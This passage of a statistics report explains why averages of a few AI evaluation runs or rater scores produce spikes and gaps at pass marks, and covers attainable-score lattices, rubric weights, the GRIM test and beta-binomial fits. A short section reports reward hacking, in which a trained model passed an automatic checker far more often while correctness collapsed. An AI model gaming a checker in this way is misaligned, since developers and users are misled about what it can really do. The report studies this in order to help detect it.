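# False spikes at score thresholds: what averaging a few ratings or pass/fail results does to a histogram

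## How items are scored and why a spike at a threshold matters

AI developers often run a model on the same task several times, or ask several raters to mark the same answer, and then average the results into one score. Analysts plot the scores for a whole set of tasks as a histogram, a chart in which the height of each bar shows the number of scores in a range. When only a few results go into each average, the score can take only a few values, and the histogram has spikes and gaps that come from arithmetic alone. Sometimes a spike or gap falls at a pass mark, and it looks as if a training process or a person had raised scores to reach it.

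Take 900 tasks. A model attempts each of them eight times, every attempt either passes or fails, and the task's score is its share of passes. That allows nine scores: 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. A task counts as solved if its score is at least 0.5. Now suppose that all nine scores are equally common, with 100 tasks at each, and that an analyst sorts them into ten bins of equal width:

```
score        tasks
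0.0 to 0.1   ##########  100
0.1 to 0.2   ##########  100
0.2 to 0.3   ##########  100
0.3 to 0.4   ##########  100
0.4 to 0.5                 0
0.5 to 0.6   ##########  100   <- pass mark at 0.5
0.6 to 0.7   ##########  100
0.7 to 0.8   ##########  100
0.8 to 0.9   ##########  100
0.9 to 1.0   ##########  100
```

The bin just below the pass mark, from 0.4 to 0.5, contains no tasks, while the bin just above it contains 100. Nothing has altered these scores. The lower bin is empty because every score is a multiple of one eighth, and no such multiple falls inside it (0.5 itself goes into the next bin up). An analyst who did not know about the eight runs could easily suspect that someone had raised the scores that fell just short.

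### Items, repeats and thresholds

An item is one prompt, task or response that receives its own score. Other names are common. For example, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, call a task an "instance" and each attempt at it a "sample". A repeat is one of the pass/fail results or ratings that go into an item's score, and n is the number of repeats. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) runs each of 500 tasks ten times, so it has 500 items and n is 10. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do engineering work on business software, sets n to 5 to balance statistical reliability against practical limits on the evaluation. Values this small are normal because each extra repeat means running the agent again on every task.

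An item's score is the average of its ratings or pass/fail results. Five passes in eight runs give a score of 0.625, and ratings of 3 and 4 from two raters give a score of 3.5.

A pass/fail item has an underlying pass rate, p, which is the share of passes it would show over unlimited repeats. Nobody observes p directly. Milletarì and Kundu treat it as a fixed but unknown number for a given task and agent, and note that tasks with identical underlying rates can show different observed rates after a limited number of attempts. An item with p = 0.5 has only about a 27% chance of scoring exactly 0.5 on eight runs. The model may pass one such item three times and another five times. With a pass mark of 0.5, the first item fails and the second succeeds, though the model is equally good at both.

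The pass mark, or threshold t, is the lowest score at which an item passes, earns a reward or qualifies for selection. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, sets its threshold at 85% of the available score and also requires a minimum score on each part of the marking scheme. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' output. The judge scores answers from 0 to 5, and an answer needs 4.0 to be accepted.

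Developers also use thresholds to choose training data, where the rule may keep items below a threshold or between two. *Vela* (2026) describes a filter that takes four responses to each task and keeps the task if their mean score is between 0.2 and 0.8, which removes very easy and very hard tasks. In a case similar to the opening one, Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) present *sGPO*, a method for making reinforcement learning more efficient. They sample eight answers to each question from the untrained model and drop any question with a success rate above 0.75, because a model learns little from what it can already do. They also note that with eight samples the success rate can only be a multiple of one eighth, and they sort the remaining questions using cut-offs that line up with those values. This limit on possible scores is not always reported, and a reader who sees only the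 histogram has no way to know about it.

### Why analysts look for bunching

The bars on either side of a threshold deserve a close look because a small gain in score there can change the pass rate a lot. In *EverydayBench*, lowering the pass mark from 85% to 75% would raise the share of runs that pass from 31.72% to 53.86%, so more than a fifth of all runs score within ten points below the mark. A developer who added ten points to those runs alone would report a far better result, whether or not the work had become more useful. The same ten points added to a run at 40% would not change the pass rate.

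Optimisation pressure is training or selection that rewards a model for getting scores past the threshold. It can make a model much better at satisfying the scoring rule at the expense of what the rule was supposed to measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an extreme example from reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of responses that passed the checker's tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This happened with all five random seeds. It is usually called reward hacking, which *RubricArmor* (2026), following earlier work, defines as a gain on an imperfect proxy that lowers the true objective.

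That experiment concerned acceptance by a checker, and it does not show what a histogram of averaged scores would look like under similar pressure. But if reward depends on reaching a threshold, and training or selection can influence the score precisely enough, an analyst would expect many items just past the threshold and few just short of it. This pattern is called bunching, which means that more items fall at or just above a threshold than the rest of the distribution predicts.

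School exams are a well-documented case. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied the Regents Examinations, which New York students take to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100, with important cut-offs at 55 and 65, and for years teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. The histogram dips just below both cut-offs and spikes at or just above them. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a cut-off, or about 6% of all core exams.

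The events that followed are more convincing evidence of manipulation than the shape of the plot. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly missed the threshold, and manipulation fell by roughly 80%. In 2012 it moved marking to central sites, with teachers from other schools, and the manipulation disappeared. A spike caused by arithmetic would have remained after the markers changed.

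### The reasoning behind density tests

Economists have a formal test for this suspicion. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, introduces it with a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give a real drug in room A and a placebo in room B. If the patients find out, room A gets crowded. Similarly, if people can choose their side of a score cut-off, surprisingly many will just qualify and surprisingly few will just miss. If nobody has precise control over the score, luck decides who lands just above or just below the cut-off. The density of the score, meaning how common scores are around each point, should then be continuous at the cut-off, so it may rise or fall there but should not jump. A density test estimates the density separately on each side and checks whether the gap is larger than chance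 would produce.

People need precise control over a score to produce a jump at the threshold. McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, where every candidate wants more than half the vote, and found no jump at the winning line. Candidates can influence the count but can't control it to the last ballot. The test did find strong evidence of manipulation in roll-call votes inside the House, where members know how their colleagues vote and can trade promises over future bills. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model in which a teacher can set students' scores exactly. The teacher's best policy produces a bunch of scores just above the cut-off.

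Something like this distinction carries over to repeated runs. Suppose that training raises an item's underlying pass rate from 0.4 to 0.6, comfortably past a threshold of 0.5. On eight runs that item will still score below 0.5 about one time in six, and when it passes it will often land well above the line. So training that merely makes a model better at a task tends to move its scores up in a blur. A sharp pile right at the threshold is more likely to need something that acts on the score itself, such as re-running the items that just missed and keeping the better result. (New York's schools were doing something close to this with exam papers.)

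McCrary adds that the manipulation has to run in one direction. If teachers pushed some students over the line and pulled an equal number of others under it, the totals on each side would not change and the test would not detect the manipulation. A reward for passing only pushes scores upwards, so this exception matters less for AI scores.

The trouble comes from a different assumption, that a score can take any value near the cut-off. An average of a few whole numbers cannot. Strictly speaking, a vote share cannot either, because it is an average of yes-or-no results, but a House election averages tens of thousands of ballots, so neighbouring vote shares are close enough together that this hardly matters. With eight runs, neighbouring scores are 0.125 apart, so the next score below 0.5 is 0.375. It then makes little sense to ask whether the density is continuous at 0.5, and a test for continuity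 there may report a jump in data that nobody has manipulated.

Economists know about this problem. Cerqueti and Ventura (2026) say in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* that tests of McCrary's type can assess manipulation only when the score has a continuous distribution, and that scores with a finite number of values are standard in empirical work. Tests for such scores exist, but an analyst has to know to use one.

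### Spikes that are not bunching

The set of values an average can take is its score lattice, and in a histogram with narrow bins, each occupied value can appear as a spike with empty space on both sides. Scoring arithmetic also produced a spike in the New York data, though through a conversion table rather than an average. On one biology exam in June 2004, 1,820 papers scored 77, compared with 915 at 76 and 917 at 78. There is no cut-off at 77. The table converted two raw marks, 57 and 58, to 77, but only one raw mark to each neighbouring score. Before measuring any bunching, Dee and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the count by two, which gives 910 and removes the spike, and they made similar corrections elsewhere. They also found exams on which no raw mark converted to exactly 55 or 65, so the real pass mark was 56 or 66.

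Besides leaving gaps, averaging can push items over a threshold when the averages are rounded up. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses 1,548 items with two ratings each. For 725 of them, nearly half, the ratings average to a half level such as 3.5, which is rounded up to make the final label. Levels 4 and 5 account for 25.4% of the individual ratings but 36.3% of the final labels, because a 3 and a 4 together become a 4. Many more items would therefore reach a threshold of 4 than the raters' own marks suggest, even though no one had optimised anything.

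Raters can also produce spikes before any averaging, by giving certain numbers more often than the material warrants. LLM judges, the language models that developers use as graders, are well known to do this. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured the bias in five fairly small open models by asking each for random whole numbers and recording how far its answers strayed from an even spread. The bias varied with the model, the task and the range of the scale, so a correction for one judge may not suit another. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a judge that favours a score of 4. According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), several studies have found that LLM judges cluster their scores near the middle of the scale and avoid the ends.

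All of these can look like bunching in a plot, but they have different causes and leave different traces elsewhere. The score lattice depends only on the rating scale and the number of repeats, so an analyst can work it out before any items are scored, and moving the pass mark does not change it. A preference for certain numbers is visible in the single ratings and may shift when the scale is renumbered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) changed the numbers attached to each level while keeping the descriptions the same, and found no judge that was fully unaffected by the change. Bunching depends on where the threshold is, so if the pass mark had been somewhere else while the pressure was acting, the pile should have formed somewhere else too. Without the pressure, it should not have formed at all.

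A judge's preference for a score and the gaps left by averaging can also affect the histogram at the same point. If a judge that favors 4 rates every answer twice on a whole-number scale from 1 to 5, and the pass mark is 4.0, the average near the pass mark can only be 3.5, 4 or 4.5. Many answers will average exactly 4 because the judge favors that score. The histogram then has a tall spike exactly at the pass mark and nothing between 3.5 and 4, even if the model that wrote the answers was never rewarded for reaching that mark.

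## Listing the scores an item can receive

An analyst can list every score an item could receive, called its attainable scores, before anyone runs the model. This requires knowing what a single result can be worth, how many results go into the average and, on some benchmarks, how much each result counts. The analyst works out which whole-number totals can occur, then divides them all by the same number.

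### Pass/fail results over repeated runs

With n pass/fail results, an item's score is k/n, where k is the number of passes, from 0 to n. There are n + 1 possible scores, and the spacing between neighbouring scores is 1/n. For example, five runs allow six scores, 0.2 apart, and eight runs allow nine, 0.125 apart.

Developers often run each problem eight times when they select problems for reinforcement learning, as in *sGPO*. The model learns from the contrast between successful and failed attempts. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) counts the pairs of one success and one failure, which number k(n − k) for k passes in n runs. Four passes in eight runs give 16 pairs, while one pass gives 7. Problems with 0 or 8 passes give none, so the method drops them from training.

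Other teams remove more prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes removing every prompt with a pass rate above 62.5%, or 5/8. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), about a reasoning model trained on computers spread around the world, reports that training on one maths dataset barely improved rewards until its developers kept only the problems with pass rates from 12.5% to 50%. *S²R* (2025), on teaching models to check and correct their own answers, found the most stable results with pass rates from 0.1 to 0.7, and gives eight as an example number of attempts. Eight attempts can only produce multiples of 1/8, so the scores within that range run from 1/8 to 5/8.

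| Source | Rule, with eight attempts | Scores that remain |
|---|---|---|
| *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* | drop 0/8 and 8/8 | 1/8 to 7/8 (seven values) |
| *Olmo 3* | drop anything above 5/8 | 0 to 5/8 (six values) |
| *S²R* | keep 0.1 to 0.7 | 1/8 to 5/8 (five values) |
| *INTELLECT-2* | keep 12.5% to 50% | 1/8 to 4/8 (four values) |

All of this assumes that a single attempt earns either 0 or 1, so an analyst needs to know how attempts were scored as well as how many there were. In *Olmo 3*, the assumption holds for maths problems and for prompts that test whether the model follows instructions. For general chat, a language model grades each response anywhere between 0 and 1, and an average of eight such grades need not be a multiple of one eighth. For code, *Olmo 3* tried two rewards, one for passing every test and one equal to the share of tests passed. If a problem has ten tests, the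 second reward comes in tenths, so the average of eight attempts moves in steps of 1/80 and has 81 attainable scores instead of nine. *INTELLECT-2* gives no partial credit for code, because partial credit could encourage reward hacking, for example by memorising public tests, so its code scores still have only nine attainable values.

### Averaged ratings

Suppose n raters each give a whole number from 1 to m. The lowest possible total is n, when everyone gives 1, and the highest is nm. Every whole number in between is possible, because raising one rating by a point raises the total by 1. The average is the total divided by n, so it can take n(m − 1) + 1 values, spaced 1/n apart.

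Three raters on a 1-to-5 scale can produce totals from 3 to 15, so their average has 13 attainable scores: 1, 1.33, 1.67, 2, 2.33 and so on up to 5. On the same scale, two raters have nine attainable scores, and five raters have 21. A longer scale adds scores at the ends but doesn't change the spacing, so three raters on a 1-to-10 scale have 28 attainable scores, still a third of a point apart.

The formula fails when the scale skips a number or when a cleaning rule throws out some combinations of ratings. Both happen in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a large public dataset of human judgements. Annotators compared pairs of model responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three differed by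 more than 2 points, and rounded the average to the nearest whole number.

The team kept three ratings for each pair, so n is always 3, however many people judged the pair. Three positive ratings, each from 1 to 3, can make any total from 3 to 9, and three negative ratings can make any total from −9 to −3. A pair with both positive and negative ratings meets the 2-point limit only if every rating is −1 or 1, so its total must be −1 or 1. Totals of −2, 0 and 2 never occur. This gives 16 possible averages before rounding, compared with 19 if the team had kept the pairs with large disagreements.

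Rounding then sorts the 16 averages into seven labels:

| Final label | Averages that round to it |
|---|---|
| −3 | −3, −2.67 |
| −2 | −2.33, −2, −1.67 |
| −1 | −1.33, −1 |
| 0 | −0.33, 0.33 |
| 1 | 1, 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.67, 2, 2.33 |
| 3 | 2.67, 3 |

Annotators could not choose 0, but it appears as a label, only when two people slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. The labels −2 and 2 each collect three averages, while the others collect two. This may add to the peaks near −2 and 2 in the published distributions for general, science and coding prompts, but the multilingual prompts went through the same rounding and peak near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Different companies managed the two groups of annotators, and the one responsible for general, science and coding prompts may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to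 give stronger judgements. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

On another scale, a similar limit on disagreement can leave every score possible. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, used a 5-point scale and also removed responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Three ratings within 2 points of each other can still add up to any total from 3 to 15, so their average could still be any of the 13 possible scores.

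### Weighted rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. Some papers call each criterion a rubric, so a benchmark with "4,000 rubrics" may have only a few hundred tasks. When the criteria carry weights, the score is usually the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the highest total possible. The possible scores are then the sums of the different subsets of the weights, each divided by that highest total.

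Take a rubric with three criteria: A and B are worth 3 points each and C is worth 2, for a maximum of 8. There are eight ways to meet or miss them:

| Criteria met | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.25 |
| A | 3 | 0.375 |
| B | 3 | 0.375 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.625 |
| B and C | 5 | 0.625 |
| A and B | 6 | 0.75 |
| all three | 8 | 1 |

That leaves six attainable scores, because A and B are interchangeable. The scores are unevenly spaced because totals of 1, 4 and 7 are impossible, and none falls between 0.375 and 0.625. If the model answers three times and the analyst averages the three scores, most of the gaps fill in. The combined total can be any whole number from 0 to 24 except 1 and 23, which gives 23 attainable scores, including 0.5.

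Some rubrics also subtract points for mistakes. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote rubrics for 1,100 legal and financial questions. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria with whole-number weights from −10 to 10, excluding 0, and those with negative weights describe faults. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. This follows the scoring of HealthBench, an earlier medical benchmark.

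Adding a fault worth −2 to the small rubric increases the number of possible scores from six to nine. Each old total can now occur with or without the deduction, so the possible totals are −2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, still divided by 8. A response that meets A and B but commits the fault scores 0.5, which was not possible before, and one that only commits the fault scores −0.25. The benchmark's published formula removes negative values only after averaging over all questions, so an item's score can be below zero.

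For some comparisons, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula that rescales the totals so that the worst possible total becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. Under that formula, the nine scores in the example become 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. The scores still distinguish the same nine kinds of response, but nearly all of them have changed. The response that scored 0.5 before now scores 0.6, and a response now scores 0.5 if it met only A or only B, or if it met C and one of those two but committed the fault. A histogram of these scores is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which formula produced them.

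Longer rubrics need a computer, but only a few lines of code. The program starts with a total of 0, then takes each weight in turn and adds it to every total found so far:

```
totals = {0}
for w in weights:
    totals = totals | {t + w for t in totals}
maximum = sum(w for w in weights if w > 0)
scores = sorted(t / maximum for t in totals)
```

Thirty criteria have more than a billion combinations of met and unmet, but the program keeps each total only once, so it never has to go through every combination. With weights between −10 and 10, thirty criteria can make at most 301 different totals. The number can be much lower if the rubric reuses the same weights. One sample rubric in *PRBench* begins with four criteria worth 10 and four worth 7. Those eight could produce only 25 different totals between 0 and 68.

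Smaller weights leave fewer gaps. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with language models, describes a benchmark of 65 research questions whose rubrics have 6 to 21 criteria, each with a weight of 1, 2 or 3. If a rubric has at least one criterion of weight 1 and one of weight 2, every whole-number total from 0 to the maximum is possible. The average weight is about 1.8 and the average rubric has 14.3 criteria, so a typical rubric has a maximum of about 26 and roughly 27 possible scores, about 0.04 apart.

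If the weights are positive whole numbers, you can check for gaps by hand. There are no gaps if, with the weights sorted from smallest to largest, the first is 1 and each later weight is at most 1 more than the sum of all the earlier ones. The weights 1, 2, 3, 3 pass this check, but 2, 3, 3 fail because the first weight is not 1.

When weights are decimals, rounding error can make a program list the same total twice. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, weights its criteria from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Computers can't store most such decimals exactly, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly different from 0.3. Multiplying every weight by ten before adding avoids the error, and it doesn't change a score that is divided by the total weight.

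On a benchmark like *PRBench*, each task has its own weights and therefore its own list of attainable scores. A task with a maximum of 100 points and one with a maximum of 101 share no attainable scores strictly between 0 and 1. A histogram of all the tasks together can therefore look much smoother than the list for any one task. This smoothing does not apply at exactly 0 and 1, because every rubric allows those scores.

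### Items with different numbers of repeats

Even with plain pass/fail scoring, the possible scores can differ between items, because some items have fewer usable results when runs crash or time out, or when raters skip questions. *MindLoom* (2026), a method for generating difficult reasoning problems, runs a model three times on each question and takes the pass rate over the attempts that gave a readable, non-empty answer. The number of usable attempts is usually 3 but can be 2 or 1, so the possible scores across all questions are 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. A score of 1/2 always means that exactly one attempt was unusable.

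A wider range of n gives a stranger list. If a dataset pools items with anything from 3 to 10 repeats, there are 60 possible combinations of n and k, but many of them are the same fraction. Only 33 distinct scores remain. The lower half of the list is 0, 1/10, 1/9, 1/8, 1/7, 1/6, 1/5, 2/9, 1/4, 2/7, 3/10, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5, 3/7, 4/9 and 1/2, and the upper half mirrors it. The values around 1/2 look like this:

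| Score | Decimal | Repeats that can give it | Distance to next score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 | 0.375 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 2/5 | 0.400 | 5, 10 | 0.029 |
| 3/7 | 0.429 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 4/9 | 0.444 | 9 | 0.056 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.056 |
| 5/9 | 0.556 | 9 | 0.016 |
| 4/7 | 0.571 | 7 | 0.029 |
| 3/5 | 0.600 | 5, 10 | 0.025 |
| 5/8 | 0.625 | 8 | |

No item can score between 4/9 and 1/2, or between 1/2 and 5/9. Each of these gaps is five times as wide as the one between 1/10 and 1/9. The widest gaps are between 0 and 1/10 and between 9/10 and 1.

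Simple fractions have wide gaps beside them. The difference between 1/2 and k/n can be written as a fraction with denominator 2n, so the two are either equal or at least 1/(2n) apart. With n no higher than 10, every other score must be at least 1/20 away from 1/2, and the closest is actually 1/18 away. For a fraction with a denominator of 9, the same argument guarantees a gap of only 1/90 on either side. Simple fractions also occur for more values of n, as the third column shows, and this affects how common each score is as well as where it falls.

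Ratings behave the same way. If some items have three raters, some four and some five, averaging all the ratings on a 1-to-5 scale gives 41 possible scores. Keeping only three ratings per item gives 13, evenly spaced. The 41 scores look more like a continuous measurement, but the gaps next to the whole numbers are four times as wide as the narrowest gaps elsewhere.

### What rounding does to the list

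Published scores usually have one or two decimals, and rounding can move an attainable score or merge it with another. With eight runs and one decimal, 0.375 becomes 0.4 and 0.625 becomes 0.6. All nine scores remain distinct, but they are no longer evenly spaced, and two of the eleven possible one-decimal values never appear. The missing values are 0.7 and either 0.2 or 0.3, depending on how 0.25 is rounded. The usual rule rounds a half upwards, giving 0.3, so 0.2 is missing. Some software rounds a half to the nearest even digit, which gives 0.2 and leaves out 0.3.

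With eight runs, rounding to two decimals is ambiguous because four of the nine possible scores (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) end in a 5 at the third decimal. Five passes out of eight may appear as 0.63 in one table and 0.62 in another. An analyst who combines the tables would then count the same score as two different ones.

Merging is a bigger problem for the pooled list. Rounded to one decimal, 3/8, 2/5, 3/7 and 4/9 all become 0.4, and the four scores just above 1/2 all become 0.6. Only 1/2 becomes 0.5. At two decimals all 33 scores stay separate, since any two are at least 1/90 apart, but most of them move a little. For example, 2/3 goes up to 0.67 and 1/3 goes down to 0.33.

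Rounding also makes the averages of three ratings look less evenly spaced than they are. The scores 3, 3.33, 3.67 and 4 become 3, 3.3, 3.7 and 4, with a larger step in the middle. An analyst who knows n can usually recover the sum of the ratings by multiplying the rounded score by n and taking the nearest whole number. For instance, 3.7 times 3 is 11.1, so the ratings added up to 11. It is safest to record the sum and n for each item, because both are whole numbers and don't need rounding.

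### The GRIM test

If the product is not close to a whole number, something is wrong with the score or with n. Psychologists have used this idea to check published papers for errors. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) takes its name from "granularity-related inconsistency of means", where granularity means spacing. Its opening example is an invented study in which 28 people rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, and the reported mean is 5.19. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must be one too. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so the 28 ratings cannot average 5.19.

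The test has four steps:

1. Multiply the reported mean by the number of ratings.
2. Round the result to the nearest whole number.
3. Divide that by the number of ratings, and round to as many decimals as the paper reports.
4. Compare the answer with the reported mean. If they differ, the mean is impossible.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 articles from three leading psychology journals. Most had no suitable data or had samples too large for the test, which left 71 they could check. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained enough that they called the problems substantial. They requested the data behind the 21 most worrying articles. In nine cases they received the data or enough detail to check it, and they confirmed at least one reporting error in each.

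The figure of half covers only the articles the test could check, and one impossible mean can be a typing error. The causes in those nine cases were mostly mundane. In several, the researchers had misreported group sizes or overlooked missing answers. In another, a spreadsheet formula covered the wrong cells.

The same mistakes are easy to make with AI scores. Suppose a table lists an item's score as 0.60 from eight runs. Four passes would give 0.5 and five would give 0.625, so 0.60 is impossible. Five runs can produce 0.60, so perhaps three of the eight crashed and the analyst forgot to say so.

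The test also works on the overall result of a benchmark. A percentage with one decimal is a fraction with three, so the test can check samples of up to about a thousand. With 500 tasks and one pass/fail run each, every result is a multiple of 0.2%, so 61.3% can't be right. With ten runs of each task there are 5,000 results and the spacing falls to 0.02%, so the test can't detect errors at that precision. scrutiny's *GRIM*, the guide to a free software package that automates the test, gives the chance that a random value fails as (10^D − NL)/10^D, or zero if that is negative, for a mean with D decimals, N people and L ratings from each. For 28 people, one rating each and two decimals, the chance is 72%.

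### Where the test misleads

People have used the test on data that doesn't suit it. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary posted in July without peer review, sets out five conditions for using it. The raw scores must be whole numbers, and the mean must be a direct average of them. The analyst must also know the correct sample size, how many decimals the authors reported and which rounding rule they used. If the raw scores aren't whole numbers, failing the test doesn't show that the mean is impossible. If the sample size or the number of decimals is in doubt, the analyst can call the mean impossible only under a stated assumption.

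One of its examples concerns a dispute over whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each participant's score as a single rating and found several impossible means. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which makes the spacing between possible means two or three times finer, so some of the reported means were possible after all. An analyst could make the same mistake with an AI benchmark if a judge rates accuracy and clarity separately and the published score is the average of the two. Dividing by n doesn't work for a weighted rubric, so the analyst has to compare the score with the list of subset totals.

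Dropped trailing zeros also cause false alarms. Many programs print 0.60 as 0.6, so a reader can't tell whether the score was rounded to one decimal or two. The item with eight runs can't score 0.60, but a printed 0.6 could be 0.625 rounded to one decimal.

The rounding rule alone can determine whether a reported mean counts as possible. The 2026 commentary discusses a medical trial that reported a mean of 5.67 for 40 people on a scale with whole-number scores. A total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which normally rounds up to 5.68, so the commentary counts 5.67 as a failure, though a borderline one. Brown and Heathers accepted a final 5 rounded in either direction, so 5.67 passes under their rule. Their more lenient rule makes more sense for eight-run pass rates, because four of the nine possible values end in such a 5, and a strict test would flag 0.62 as impossible even when it was correctly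 computed from 0.625.

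## Predicting the histogram without optimisation pressure

Spikes in a histogram can occur only at attainable scores. To predict their heights, an analyst needs to know how often items get each score when nothing has pushed them towards a threshold. For pass/fail results, this depends on the number of repeats and how the underlying pass rates vary across items. For ratings, it depends on how often raters give each number and how often they agree.

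### One item

Take an item with underlying pass rate p and n independent attempts. The chance of exactly k passes is

```
P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k passes and n − k failures can occur, and the rest of the formula is the chance of any one such order. The formula gives the binomial distribution.

With eight attempts and p = 0.7, there are 28 orders with six passes, so the formula gives the item a 28 × 0.7^6 × 0.3^2, or about 30%, chance of scoring 0.75. It has about a 25% chance of scoring 0.625 and a 20% chance of scoring 0.875. It can never score exactly 0.7. About 6% of the time, it scores below 0.5.

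### Many items

The expected share of items at each score is the average of P(k) over all the items. That average depends on the whole distribution of pass rates, so knowing the mean is not enough. Suppose every item gets four attempts. In one benchmark all items have p = 0.5, and in another half have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.8. The mean pass rate is 0.5 in both.

| Score | All items at p = 0.5 | Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 |
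|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 20.6% |
| 0.25 | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 15.4% |
| 0.75 | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 20.6% |

A score of exactly 0.5 is the most common result on one benchmark and the least common on the other. An analyst who assumed all items were alike would expect a tall bar at 0.5 on both.

A useful benchmark case is a uniform spread, where every pass rate between 0 and 1 is equally common. Each of the n + 1 attainable scores then has probability exactly 1/(n + 1), whatever n is. You can see why without any calculus. Pick p at random between 0 and 1. Simulate each attempt by picking another random number between 0 and 1, and count a pass if it is below p. That makes n + 1 random numbers, all picked in the same way, so when you sort them, p is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions. The number of passes is the number of values below p, so every count from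 0 to n is equally likely. The integral gives the same answer:

```
∫ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) dp  =  C(n, k) × k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!  =  1 / (n + 1)
```

The example at the start of the report, with 900 tasks and 100 at each of nine scores, is what uniform pass rates produce on average. In a real set of 900 tasks, each count would vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 9, so 88 tasks at one score and 109 at the next would be unremarkable.

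### Estimating the spread of pass rates

Treating the observed scores as the pass rates overstates the spread of those rates, because a score includes the luck of a few attempts. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) give the variance of a score averaged over n results as the variance of the underlying pass rates p plus the average of p(1 − p)/n. For uniform pass rates and eight attempts, that is 0.083 + 0.021 = 0.104. An analyst who puts the eight-attempt scores into the binomial formula as pass rates counts the luck twice and predicts that 16.3% of items will score 0, when the correct figure is 11.1%.

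A better method is to choose a flexible curve for the pass rates and fit it to the counts of passes. The usual choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The height of the curve at pass rate p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), and the mean is α/(α + β). The curve is flat when α and β are both 1, has a hump in the middle when both are above 1, and is U-shaped when both are below 1, with most items near 0 or 1.

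Multiplying this curve by the binomial formula just raises the two powers, to p^(α + k − 1) and (1 − p)^(β + n − k − 1). The average therefore has a closed form, called the beta-binomial distribution:

```
P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)
```

B is the beta function, which any statistics package can compute. With α = β = 1 the formula reduces to 1/(n + 1).

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of fit on simulated data. They drew 10,000 pass rates from a uniform distribution and simulated 100 attempts at each problem. An older method converted the counts to observed rates, sorted those into bins of unequal width and fitted a beta curve to the bins. This put far too much weight on low pass rates. Fitting the beta-binomial directly to the counts recovered the flat shape much better. The direct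 fit also works when some problems have more attempts than others, since each problem enters the formula with its own n.

One beta curve is usually enough when data are scarce. Tironi and colleagues fitted up to four curves added together and compared the fits using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. Across 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with various numbers of attempts, a single curve was best by this criterion in 95% of the fits. The exception was a set of 3,600 science questions, where one curve was always best with five attempts per question, but three quarters of the fits needed at least two curves from 35 attempts upwards. A single curve fitted to five-run scores is therefore reasonable for predicting another five-run histogram, but riskier for predicting a 40-run histogram.

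### A worked U-shaped case

Many AI tasks are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) gives results for eight attempts per item on three datasets, made from contracts, peer reviews and hospital records, before reinforcement learning started:

| Dataset | 0/8 | 1/8 to 7/8 | 8/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
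| ContractNLI | 5.3% | 18.8% | 75.8% |
| ICLR Review | 8.6% | 21.9% | 69.5% |
| MIMIC Readmit | 14.6% | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| Uniform pass rates, for comparison | 11.1% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

On the hospital data, α = 0.28 and β = 0.11 come close to the observed shares. The formula then predicts the following for 1,000 items:

```
score   items
0       ###############                                           149
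0.125   #####                                                      47
0.25    ###                                                        34
0.375   ###                                                        31
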